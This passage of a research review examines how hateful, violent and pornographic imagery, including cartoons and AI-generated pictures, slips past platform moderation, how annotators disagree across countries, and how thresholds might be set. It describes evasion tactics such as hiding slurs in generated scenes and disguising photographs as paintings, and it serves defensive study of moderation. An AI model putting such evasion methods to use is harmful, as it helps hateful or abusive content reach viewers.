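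An assessment that the Board commissioned provides better evidence about cartoons. It found that people had used the Squidward format for several kinds of antisemitic message. Posts with blunt terms such as "Holohoax" had become much rarer since October 2020, but users still implied Holocaust denial through memes and cartoons. According to the assessment, people often use children's characters "to bypass content moderation systems and target younger audiences". The assessment relied mainly on a search tool for public posts, which could find the cartoons that Meta had missed but not the ones it had removed. It therefore can't show whether a cartoon is more likely to stay up than the same claim in plain text.

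Meta's reviewers marked posts denying the Holocaust only as "hate speech", and the company could not tell the Board how well its systems removed them. The Board recommended more detailed labels, which would also let Meta measure how often it wrongly removes posts that condemn Holocaust denial.

### The man and the devil, and Meta's turn to user reports

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a digitally created picture of a bearded man in a kippah and a jacket with a Star of David. He is laughing with a red, horned devil, both with their hands clasped. The caption claimed that Jews enable every evil force on the planet and blackmail politicians and media figures. Another user reported the post and appealed when Meta left it up.

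When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta agreed that the post broke its rule on harmful stereotypes and removed it. The Board published its decision on 11 June 2026. Meta based its explanation on the claim about blackmail, which is in the caption. Software could have flagged the post from the words alone, so the post's artistic style can't be the whole reason Meta missed it. The picture conveys a similar accusation by showing the man and the devil with the same pose and laugh, but Meta did not say whether it would have removed the picture without the caption.

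The decision also reports that, to reduce mistaken removals, Meta has been "relying more on reports from users instead of proactive detection" for many kinds of violation, including hateful conduct. This could help in one way with hateful cartoons, because a viewer from the group under attack may recognise a stereotype that a classifier would miss.

But a report requires somebody to see the cartoon, recognise it as hateful and object to it. In *How social media users perceive different forms of online hate speech*, Schmid, Kümpel and Rieger (2022) treat recognising hate speech and having an attitude towards it as separate steps. People who follow an account because they enjoy its racist cartoons may recognise the hate and not want to report it. Even when someone reports a post, the platform has to judge it correctly, and Meta failed to do that six times with the Squidward post.

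It will be hard to tell whether the change leaves more hateful cartoons online. Meta is developing new measures of precision and reviewer performance but had not yet shared the data with the Board. Precision would not fall if Meta missed more cartoons. The Board has also asked Meta to track how often posts attack particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, but Meta declined, citing limited resources.

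### Stylized images of anti-Muslim hate in India

*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) covers 1,326 posts of AI-made images from India, shared on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Some showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. Others sexualised Muslim women, illustrated conspiracy theories or depicted violence against Muslims in an attractive style. Users had reported 187 of the posts, and the platforms had removed one.

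If all 187 posts broke the platforms' rules, the platforms missed more than 99% of them even after they were reported. Some may not have broken them, because CSOH chose posts using a United Nations definition of hate rather than each platform's own rules. The snake pictures are the clearest cases, since they compare a religious group to animals, as the rat caricature does. Image generators may also have failed by producing these pictures, since OpenAI's policy for DALL·E, one of the tools CSOH names, counted such comparisons as hate.

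CSOH argues that animated styles made violent and hateful content seem palatable or even funny, and helped it reach more young people. Its main example is the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company known for gentle family films. Hateful posts surged in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were popular.

The surge shows that people who post hate adopted a popular style, but not that the style made their posts more persuasive. CSOH's researchers sorted the posts by theme and interpreted them, but did not test how viewers reacted. They also did not give viewers' ages or compare engagement with Ghibli-style and photographic images. A fair comparison would be difficult with these data, because 24.1 million of the 27.3 million interactions that CSOH counted were views on X, and it did not count views on Facebook or Instagram. A style popular on X would therefore seem to attract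 far more engagement than one equally popular on Instagram.

The sample also can't show how common such images are in India, because CSOH chose the 297 accounts for their record of posting hate. It can't show whether stylized hate escapes removal more often than photographic hate either, because there is no separate removal rate for each.

### Cruelty dressed as children's cartoons

#### The Elsagate videos

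In 2017, internet users began warning one another about YouTube videos in which popular children's characters hurt each other, stole alcohol or drank from toilets. They called this Elsagate, after Elsa from the Disney film *Frozen*. Many of the videos had innocent thumbnails and titles, so parents and software could easily mistake them for ordinary cartoons.

For *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues labelled 4,797 videos and judged 929 of them "disturbing". YouTube had removed only 20.5% of the disturbing videos, which had been online for an average of 942 days. YouTube's rules may have allowed some of the rest, because the researchers counted as disturbing anything aimed at toddlers that would get a film rating stricter than "suitable for all ages", including frightening scenes of injections.

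They also built a classifier that separated appropriate from inappropriate videos with 84.3% accuracy. It used titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as view counts, but not the video itself. Titles were a strong clue in their data, where 82.6% of the Elsagate-related videos with "spiderman" in the title were disturbing. But a filter that relied on such words would also block harmless Spider-Man cartoons, and an uploader could evade it by choosing a different title.

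The researchers used this classifier in a simulation of a toddler clicking on YouTube's recommendations at random. Starting from a harmless search such as "Peppa Pig", the simulated toddler had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks. The estimate is rough because the classifier misclassified nearly one in six labelled videos.

Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila (2019), in *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon*, used the pictures and movement in the videos instead. They trained networks small enough for phones on cartoons collected in February 2018, then tested two of the networks on cartoons from September.

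| Network | Accuracy on February's videos | Accuracy on September's videos |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 96.1% | 62.0% |
| NASNet | 95.3% | 92.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on disturbing and harmless videos, so guessing would score 50%. SqueezeNet initially looked slightly better than NASNet, but on new videos it did little better than guessing. NASNet's result is impressive for its time and shows that software can learn to detect disturbing cartoons when its training data contain enough of them.

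It is less certain what NASNet learned. The harmless cartoons came from official channels such as Cartoon Network and Disney Channel, while the disturbing ones came from channels that Reddit users had complained about, so a network could do well by telling professional animation from low-budget animation. Ishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that low production quality may be part of what people mean by Elsagate. A detector that relied on it would block harmless amateur cartoons and miss cruelty in polished ones. Image and video generators have since made polished animation cheap to produce, so production quality has probably become a less useful clue.

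#### AI-made cartoons

Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025) reports that by May 2025, YouTube was dealing with a new wave of videos that put cute AI-made cats and Minions (small yellow film characters) in nightmarish scenes. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) reports that YouTube does not require labels on animated AI videos for children, so parents often have to identify them without help.

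China has had a similar problem. Zhang Caole (2026) reports in *莫让AI魔改动画成“数字毒饵”* that Douyin, a Chinese video app, acted against 23,400 items and 1,300 accounts that presented vulgar or violent AI versions of classic cartoons as early education or children's animation. These figures don't include what Douyin missed. Zhang Huihui (2026) writes in the newspaper commentary *规范AI动画生产，护佑儿童健康成长* that some videos begin with harmless scenes and become harmful only in the middle.

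*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes bright, film-quality cartoons on TikTok in which fruit and vegetables torture and dismember one another. TikTok bans extreme violence, and Pugnana suggests that these videos may escape the ban because they look innocuous. The article gives examples but does not count the videos or compare their removal rate with that of realistic gore.

Some of these videos would be hard for software to judge even if it recognised everything in them. In one, a "Carrot Khalifah" tells an army of carrots that their state will rise again, echoing a slogan of the Islamic State. A viewer could take this as propaganda or as a joke at the group's expense, and the imagery gives little indication of which the maker intended. Pugnana notes that the poster used hashtags common among the group's supporters, but that committed supporters do not seem to have made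 these videos.

In the most serious case, 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* reports that people had used AI to make footage of real killings look like a Minions film. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X had removed many of the videos, but others stayed up until the journalists asked about them. On the making view of harm, an imaginary carrot's death injures nobody, but these videos record the killing of a real person, so a platform that treated all cartoons as fiction would be wrong about them.

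#### How well newer models review AI-made videos

For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 AI-made videos with child-related tags from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese network RedNote. Three child-education experts labelled the risks to children aged about three to six, using 26 labels in six broad categories. The table gives F1 scores pooled over all the labels.

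| Model | Six categories | 26 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.752 | 0.501 |
| GPT-4o | 0.590 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.418 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with repeated questions | 0.698 | 0.450 |

In the last row, several copies of the model work together. One generates questions about possible risks, another answers them from the video's frames, and a third determines whether there is enough evidence or more questions are needed. The model can also use the experts' written rules and notes on earlier videos. Most of the improvement came from the questions, which raised the score on 26 labels from 0.241 to 0.432 without the written rules.

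The scores are only indirect evidence about cruelty, because Mi and colleagues do not give separate scores for violence or horror. The most frequent labels included distorted bodies and mistaken anatomy, such as a cat with two heads, so a model could do well mainly by spotting the typical faults of AI video.

In one example, the method missed a disturbing detail that flashed up briefly, because it looked at only 64 evenly spaced frames. In a one-minute clip, that is about one frame a second, so it would catch a half-second flash only about half the time. In another example, it mistook a harmless cartoon pig's stiff movements for abnormal behaviour, apparently because being asked about risks made it more likely to report them.

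### Messages concealed in ordinary scenes

Cruelty in cartoons is usually visible, even though the cartoons may look harmless. Some AI-made images conceal a slur or a hateful symbol in an ordinary scene, such as a forest or a street, where viewers notice it more easily from a distance. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,571 such images. In *UnsafeBench*, which the lead researcher also worked on, classifiers missed some hateful symbols that were in plain view.

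The new collection has 604 images with slurs or other hateful terms and 967 with symbols such as the swastika. The detectors also classified the plain messages, 23 in words and 39 as symbols, for comparison. The table gives the share of images that some of the detectors flagged.

| Detector | Plain words | Concealed words | Plain symbols | Concealed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
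| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 2.2% | 59.0% | 4.6% |

GPT-4o flagged every plain message but almost none of the concealed ones. Asking vision-language models to look for the main pattern step by step did not help much. LLaVA-Next did best with that prompt, at 10.2% for words and 9.0% for symbols, while GPT-4o flagged fewer images than before.

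Q16 did best of the six classifiers, but its score may overstate how well it detects concealed hate. The concealed images were all hateful, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and Q16 had flagged many harmless images in *UnsafeBench*. If it behaved similarly here, it could have flagged many of the hateful images because of the scene rather than the message. The comparison with plain messages is also rough, because there were so few plain slurs that each one counts for more than four percentage points.

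People could see the concealed messages without much difficulty. The three annotators recognised the message at once in 1,031 of the images, although they knew what to look for. Gemini 2 flagged only 7.2% of the words and 5.4% of the symbols in those images.

The models seem to have failed to detect the messages at all, rather than detecting them and classifying them as harmless. In another test, Qu and colleagues asked the vision-language models what was concealed in 260 pictures with only digits hidden in them. Gemini 2 was the most accurate, at 9.5%. The researchers also found that CLIP, whose image network several of the models use, represented pictures of the same scene similarly, whatever message they contained.

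A possible remedy is to blur the pictures, which removes distracting detail. When the researchers blurred them and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. They also trained a version of CLIP on these images and on harmless ones with concealed digits and objects. It was 93.8% accurate on held-out examples, half of them harmless. But the training and test pictures probably shared most of the same 62 messages, so this does not show that it would recognise a new symbol. The vision-language models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better even without blurring.

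### Whether a softer style softens the effect on viewers

These detection failures matter less if hateful cartoons affect viewers less than realistic images do, and more if a charming style makes hate easier to accept. CSOH and Pugnana both believe cute styles make violence seem normal, but they base this on the posts themselves rather than on tests with viewers. Good evidence is lacking. Schmid, Schulze and Drexel write in *Memes, humor, and the far right's strategic mainstreaming* (2025) that little is known about the actual effects of the features that make far-right content appealing.

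The closest research concerns humour. For *Humorous hate speech on social media*, Schmid (2023) asked 41 people to think aloud about hateful memes and measured the response times of 65 others. Such research can show how people interpret a hateful joke, but humour differs from depiction style, since a photograph can carry a cruel joke and a Ghibli-style picture of a lynching need not be funny. Response times can't show whether a meme changed anyone's opinion of the group it attacked.

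Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same attack as a photograph, a cartoon or a grim sketch, with each person seeing only one version. They could then measure how upset people were, what they thought of the targeted group and whether they would report the picture. A cartoon might upset people less than a photograph but worsen their opinion of the group just as much. On a platform that relies on user reports, the cartoon would then be more likely to stay up.

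## Disagreement among the people who label images

If two people disagree about whether a cartoon is hateful, a detector will be wrong by one person's standard. Disagreement between labellers therefore limits how informative an error rate can be, and labellers disagree a lot about hateful memes.

### How people make labels and measure agreement

A team usually starts with a written definition and some examples. Several annotators label each picture separately, and the majority label becomes the official one. That label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a meme that split the annotators three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agreed.

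When opinion is closely divided, the majority label also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of the people in a country would call a meme hateful, a randomly drawn panel of five has a 68% chance of producing a majority for "hateful". A second panel drawn from the same country and given the same instructions would reach the same verdict only 57% of the time.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pictures that both annotators give the same label. Here are invented results for two people who each labelled 100 memes.

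| | B: hateful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 20 | 10 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but some of that is luck. Each of them called 30% of the memes hateful, and two people who did so at random would still agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa can fall while percentage agreement rises. Suppose two people label 100 memes. They agree that 2 are hateful and 90 are harmless, and each flags 4 that the other passes. They agree on 92% of the memes but have a kappa of only 0.29, because nearly all their agreement is about obviously harmless memes.

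Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing labels and graded scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones. For the 100 memes in the table, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. None of these measures can show that a label is right, because two annotators who share a prejudice would score a perfect 1.

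People agree well about what is in a picture. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), two annotators answered mostly factual questions about 100 generated images, and their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.8. They agreed perfectly on whether a person was present, but only moderately (0.56) on whether there was a flag. Agreement tends to be lower when people judge harm, as in *UnsafeBench*, where it was 0.47.

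### The same memes in five countries

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) measured how much the labels depend on who the annotators are. The researchers took 300 memes from a website where users add captions to well-known pictures. The memes covered 15 topics, including Islam, Germany, law enforcement and feminism. The researchers left out memes that relied on wordplay or made sense without the picture. They used software to translate the English captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, asked native speakers to correct the translations, and put the new captions on the same pictures.

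At least five native speakers in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India or China then labelled each version. Everyone received the United Nations definition of hate speech with examples in their own language, and could answer "hate speech", "non-hate speech" or "I don't know". The majority decided each country's label, and the researchers collected more votes to break ties. In all, 445 people took part.

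| Country | Memes labelled hateful | Alpha within the country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 0.47 |
| Germany | 59% | 0.45 |
| Mexico | 55% | 0.39 |
| India | 60% | 0.40 |
| China | 63% | 0.43 |

On average, any two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the United States and India least often, on 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. They split four to one on another 30% and three to two on the remaining 26%.

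Some of this disagreement would occur whatever the annotators' nationality, because each panel had only five people. To estimate how much, Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew pairs of panels at random from the annotators of all five countries. These mixed panels disagreed on 21% of the memes. Nationality therefore seems to account for about 5 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement between an average pair of countries, and about 12 of the 33 between the United States and India. Its true share could be larger, because two panels from the same country might agree more often than two mixed ones.

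Agreement between countries also varied by topic. Their labels matched on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people, where American and Chinese labels matched 42% of the time. The memes about transgender people used only three pictures with different captions, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

#### Why the annotators disagreed

Where American and Indian labels for a meme differed, Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain why. Of the explanations, 53.6% concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms and values, and 31% concerned history and politics, or stereotypes that exist in one country but not the other. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%, and the remaining 10.3% were ambiguous cases that may have reflected personal taste or careless labelling.

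These percentages probably overstate the role of culture. The seven people were explaining other people's votes, and they knew the two countries had disagreed, which invites a cultural explanation. When the American panel split three to two on a meme, a different American panel might have reached the opposite majority.

Cultural knowledge very likely explains one of the disagreements. A meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" counted as hate speech only in Germany. On New Year's Eve in 2015, crowds in Cologne committed assaults and thefts that led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a bitter dispute over refugees. A German annotator is likely to recognise the reference, but a Mexican one may see a harmless joke about a party. The Mexican annotator may be no more lenient about hate speech, and might well change the label after learning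 what happened in Cologne. Other disagreements, such as those over transgender people, may persist even when everybody understands the meme.

#### What a perfect copy of American labels would get wrong

A model that copied the American labels perfectly would match the Indian labels on only 67% of these memes. The published percentages also allow a rough breakdown of its errors.

| | Indian label: hateful | Indian label: harmless |
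|---|---|---|
| American label: hateful | 117 | 36 |
| American label: harmless | 63 | 84 |

By Indian standards, the model would miss 63 of 180 hateful memes (35%) and flag 36 of 120 harmless ones (30%), even though it would get a perfect score on an American test.

### Whose labels the models match

In 2024, Bui and colleagues tested five large vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on every language version of the memes, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model's answers matched the American labels best. On the English memes, GPT-4o's answers matched 75.8% of the American labels but only 63.1% of the Indian labels. Writing the instructions in another language made no consistent difference, and naming the target country usually lowered agreement with the labels slightly.

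American annotators may have agreed with one another more than the others did, which would make their labels less noisy and easier to match. An earlier study of written posts, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), suggests that noise does not fully explain the difference. On posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels but only 87% of those from Singapore.

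The companies have since replaced these models. More recently, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on existing collections of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Most of the memes came from communities that speak these languages, though the German ones seem to be the translated memes from *Multi3Hate*. The researchers wrote the models' instructions either in English or in the language of the meme, and sometimes added one labelled example of each category, chosen by native speakers. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the six languages for four of the models.

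| Model | English instructions | Local-language instructions | English, with examples | Local language, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.667 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.523 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that local-language instructions significantly improve detection, but the averages barely support this. Without examples, the instructions helped only one of the four models, Gemini, and by a trivial amount. Adding examples helped GPT-4o-mini and Llama more clearly.

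The language of the instructions can change which errors a model makes. With English instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged 22% of the harmless Arabic memes and missed 14% of the hateful ones. With Arabic instructions, it flagged 57% and missed 7%. With English instructions, Gemini flagged only 4% of the harmless Arabic memes but missed half of the hateful ones.

Translating captions into English first, a common shortcut, made results worse. In one Arabic meme, someone in a lovers' quarrel makes a complaint that software translates as "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take the original as comic exaggeration, but a model that receives the English version may classify it as hatred of women.

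Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models converge on Western norms. Their scores are weak evidence for that, since Gemini did better on the Arabic memes (0.756) than on the English ones (0.650). The collections differ in difficulty and in how they define hate, so a higher score in one language doesn't necessarily mean a better fit with its speakers' views. Each collection also has only its own set of labels, so the study can't show whether newer models' answers are still closer to Americans' labels when countries disagree about the same meme.

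### Sarcasm

People who share a language still disagree on labels. For CREHate, a text-only dataset, Lee and colleagues had people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa label 1,580 English posts. The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7%, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

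Two of the researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and assigned a likely reason to each dispute. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. In one of the British posts, the writer asks whether gay people have cards and if they are sparkly. Some readers will take this as an affectionate joke and others as mockery.

The researchers guessed at these reasons, since they did not ask the annotators. Agreement between the two researchers themselves was only 0.56 (kappa) before they discussed their differences. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to memes. A picture can convey the tone that written sarcasm lacks, but it can also add a second joke that people may misread.

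### Whether training finds the right answer or imposes one

The annotators in these cross-country studies were members of the public who were given a short definition. Small teams that train together can reach much higher agreement. For *AHA-MEMES* (2026), a collection of 5,000 Arabic memes, three native speakers trained over several rounds while Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues refined the guidelines. The annotators' kappa was 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful, 0.75 on the type of attack and 0.67 on the type of harmless meme. These figures may cover only the 1,000 test memes, which seem to be the ones all three annotators labelled.

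The guidelines settle many disputes in advance. They follow the Hateful Memes definition, so a crude insult is not hateful unless it targets people for a protected characteristic. Sarcasm counts as harmless when it targets general behaviour or institutions, such as the bureaucracy. An annotator therefore has to decide only who or what a sarcastic meme targets, not how offensive it is.

Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, measured agreement before and after annotators practised labelling. Their 15 annotators, who were linguists and language-technology researchers, classed memes about COVID-19 as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. The average kappa among three annotators was about 0.30 in a trial with 200 memes and about 0.70 in the final round.

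Some of that rise may be a real improvement. During a trial, people discover that they overlooked a detail, misread the instructions or missed a reference, and they would probably stand by their corrected labels. Experts who had not worked on the original labels later matched them 91% of the time when choosing between harmful and harmless, and 86% of the time when using all three levels. The labels therefore did not just reflect one team's habits, although the experts may have worked from the same definitions.

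But training also teaches labelers a convention for what counts as harmful, and the two projects taught different ones. Pramanick and colleagues counted mocking a person or an idea as a possible harm. One of their harmful examples ridicules American news companies by comparing them to China, implying that the companies censor the news. The same joke would be harmless under the *AHA-MEMES* guidelines because news companies are not a protected group. "Harmful" and "hateful" are different labels, but a platform would still have to choose which one to enforce. Labelers on each project could agree with one another almost perfectly and still disagree with the other project's labelers about most political satire.

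Training may also teach annotators to disregard harms that other people notice. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated images for harm on a five-point scale. Between 20 and 30 people rated each image. Raters trained in safety policy had already passed many of the images that the new raters considered biased. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same pattern for bias but the reverse for some violent images, which experts flagged and more diverse raters passed.

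The new raters' agreement score was only 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favoured images that the trained raters disagreed about, so the score is lower and the gap between the two groups is wider than they would be for ordinary pictures.

Annotators may agree more after training because they corrected mistakes or because they adopted a convention. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking annotators why they changed a label. If a Mexican annotator calls the Cologne meme hateful after a German colleague explains it, the annotator has learned a missing fact. An annotator who already understands the meme may instead change the label only because the rulebook requires it. Requiring that label can be legitimate, since a platform needs rules that its moderators apply consistently, but the label may still be wrong.

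Models can learn a convention too. Without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 46% of the hateful memes in *AHA-MEMES*, and GPT-5 caught 28%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model trained on the dataset's labels, caught 66%. Kmainasi and colleagues found that in its mistakes Gemini had read the dialect and recognised the picture correctly, but had classified veiled attacks on sects, religions or women as humour. It also flagged offensive jokes that the annotators had not labelled hateful. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, so noisy labels can't explain much of this. Gemini seems to have distinguished jokes from attacks differently than the annotators did.

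### Paintings and drawings

All this evidence concerns memes, posts and generated images. A search found no study that measures how far labellers disagree about paintings or drawings, or whether they disagree more about a drawn scene than about a photograph of the same scene. Riccio and colleagues counted all artistic nudity as safe and did not ask several people to judge each work. Pramanick and colleagues rejected every meme that contained a cartoon, on the grounds that cartoons are hard for AI systems to analyse. A detector trained on their labels would therefore have no examples of the drawings it is most likely to misjudge.

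The closest evidence comes from *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 5,372 comments that the 637 raters left on the same 1,000 images. One rater found a picture less frightening than its description because it "looks like a video game figurine, so not as scary". Conversely, a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint looked violent to many raters, who saw blood or thought that others would. Raters also disagreed about whether a distorted face was a sign of pain or a fault in the image.

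The way a picture looks therefore affects how people label it, and can make it seem milder or worse. The comments do not show how often this happens. The raters also read the description before they saw the image, which would have influenced their reactions. Measuring the effect would require several people to label the same scenes in different styles, with alpha calculated separately for each style. If alpha were much lower for cartoons, some of the detectors' apparent errors on them would be cases where people disagree about the correct label.

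### What to do about disagreement

When annotators disagree because some of them lack a fact, a platform can supply it, but if they understand the picture and still disagree, the platform has to choose whose judgement to act on.

#### One global rule

A platform can write a single rule and train every moderator and model to apply it. Users can then learn what is allowed, moderators can reach high agreement, and a picture can be treated the same way in every country. A single rule is also the simplest arrangement for a match bank, because each stored picture needs only one verdict.

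A single rule for every country need not copy one country's standard. On the *Multi3Hate* memes, a rule that followed the majority of the five countries would match all five countries' labels on 44% of the memes, four on 30% and three on 26%. On average, it would match a country's label about 84% of the time, more often than one country's labels typically match another's. But it would overrule two of the five countries on about a quarter of the memes. It would also overrule Germany on the Cologne meme, although the German annotators were the ones who recognized the attack.

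#### Local rules

Local rules would let German moderators decide about Cologne. Singh and colleagues found that some of Bluesky's labels already come from country-specific moderation services. Wang, Ren and their co-authors suggest combining large general models with small ones trained on local memes, to catch slang and references that the large models miss.

People within the same country also disagree, though. In *Multi3Hate*, alpha within each country was below 0.5, so even a rule that followed the local majority would go against the judgment of many people there. Those people may belong to a minority that the meme attacks. If most annotators in a country share a prejudice, a local majority vote will class attacks on its victims as harmless. Posts are also seen in other countries, so the platform would have to decide whether to apply the rule of the poster's country or the viewer's.

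Giving a model the name of a country is not enough either. When Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-4, it changed between 6.5% and 8% of its answers, but its answers came no closer to that country's labels. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may adapt better.

#### Predicting the spread of judgements

A model could estimate how many people would object to a picture, and which people, instead of choosing a label. It might predict that 70% of Germans but 10% of Mexicans would call the Cologne meme hateful. The platform could then remove pictures that nearly everyone condemns, leave up those that very few people do, and send the rest to a reviewer. Rastogi and colleagues favour models that can represent conflicting views in this way.

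This needs far more data than a majority vote. If opinion on a picture is evenly divided, an estimate from five annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and one from 25 annotators still has a standard error of 10. Models have not yet been shown to be good substitutes for more annotators. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma to rate images as a member of a given group would. The rank correlation between its ratings and the group's own was only about 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A larger model might do better.

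Group membership is also a weak guide to an individual's opinion. Rastogi and colleagues asked men and women how harmful the images were to them personally. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57.

Even if a platform could perfectly predict what share of people would object to an image, it would still have to decide what share is enough to act on and whether everyone's objection counts equally. If 15% of people object to a caricature, it might be a harmless joke that a few people dislike, or the objectors might be the group it depicts as rats.

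## Ways to reduce both kinds of error

Even after a platform decides whose judgement to follow, its detector will make mistakes. Moving a single threshold for all images reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the platform needs more information about each picture, or a way to make mistakes less damaging and easier to correct.

### Separate thresholds for photographs and artworks

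A model can first recognise a picture's style, then apply a threshold chosen for that style. This can help when the same score means different things in different styles. A fairly high score from an NSFW classifier may be strong evidence of pornography in a photograph but weak evidence in a painting, because harmless nude art often scores in the middle of the scale.

Here are invented scores for 1,000 photographs and 1,000 artworks on a platform that allows nude art but bans pornography, whether photographed or drawn.

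| Score | Pornographic photographs | Harmless photographs | Pornographic artworks | Harmless artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 150 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.70–0.89 | 30 | 8 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.50–0.69 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 180 |
| Below 0.50 | 6 | 768 | 4 | 660 |

With a single threshold of 0.70, the platform misses 30 of the 240 pornographic images and wrongly flags 132 harmless ones, nearly all of them artworks. If it instead uses a threshold of 0.50 for photographs and 0.90 for artworks, it misses 26 and wrongly flags 52. Both totals fall because the stricter rule for photographs wrongly flags few additional harmless images, and the laxer rule for artworks lets through little additional pornography. But the platform now misses 20 of the 40 pornographic artworks, up from 10.

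#### Posters who disguise photographs as art

The gap between the two thresholds gives people a reason to disguise pornography. Suppose they use software to redraw 100 of the 200 pornographic photographs as oil paintings, and these then score like the other pornographic artworks.

| | Harmless images flagged | Pornography missed, no disguise | Pornography missed, 100 photographs disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
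| One threshold, 0.70 | 132 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.50 for photographs, 0.90 for artworks | 52 | 26 | 73 |
| 0.50 for photographs, all artworks exempt | 32 | 46 | 143 |

Separate thresholds still protect far more harmless art, but they now miss more pornography than the single threshold does. A complete exemption for art lets through every disguised photograph. The platform could send a reviewer the artworks that score between 0.50 and 0.89, which would reduce the 73 misses to 17 if the reviewer made no mistakes. The reviewer would have to look at 336 pictures to find the 56 pornographic ones.

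The numbers are invented, but people do use this kind of disguise, for example in the videos that turned real killings into Minions cartoons. The same trick can also work against systems that compare pictures with labels such as "Fine Art Nudity".

Real scores may also separate art from pornography less clearly. To choose a threshold for artworks, a platform would need many labelled examples of pornographic artworks. With only 40, a measured miss rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

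#### How models recognise artistic style

If the first model mistakes a photograph for a painting, the platform applies the wrong threshold. Recognising style can be difficult, and in 2024 Bluesky had not managed to separate drawn sexual images from photographed ones automatically.

In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) studied which visual features vision-language models use to recognise style. They asked two open models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, to assign artworks and buildings to styles such as Baroque, Cubism or Gothic. They cut each picture into 16 patches and analysed the models' internal representations to find recurring visual patterns, such as dense cross-hatching or trees. On early modern art, a simple classifier given only these patterns predicted Qwen3's answer for a patch with up to 95% accuracy.

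To test whether the patterns influenced the model's answers, the researchers blurred the four patches most strongly associated with the correct style. This lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer more than blurring four random patches did, so the patterns had some influence.

Six art historians from the research team then reviewed the patterns and found 93 of 128 reasonably coherent. When they compared patterns with particular artworks, they judged 29% of the patterns that the model associated with its answer irrelevant to that style, compared with more than 90% of randomly chosen patterns.

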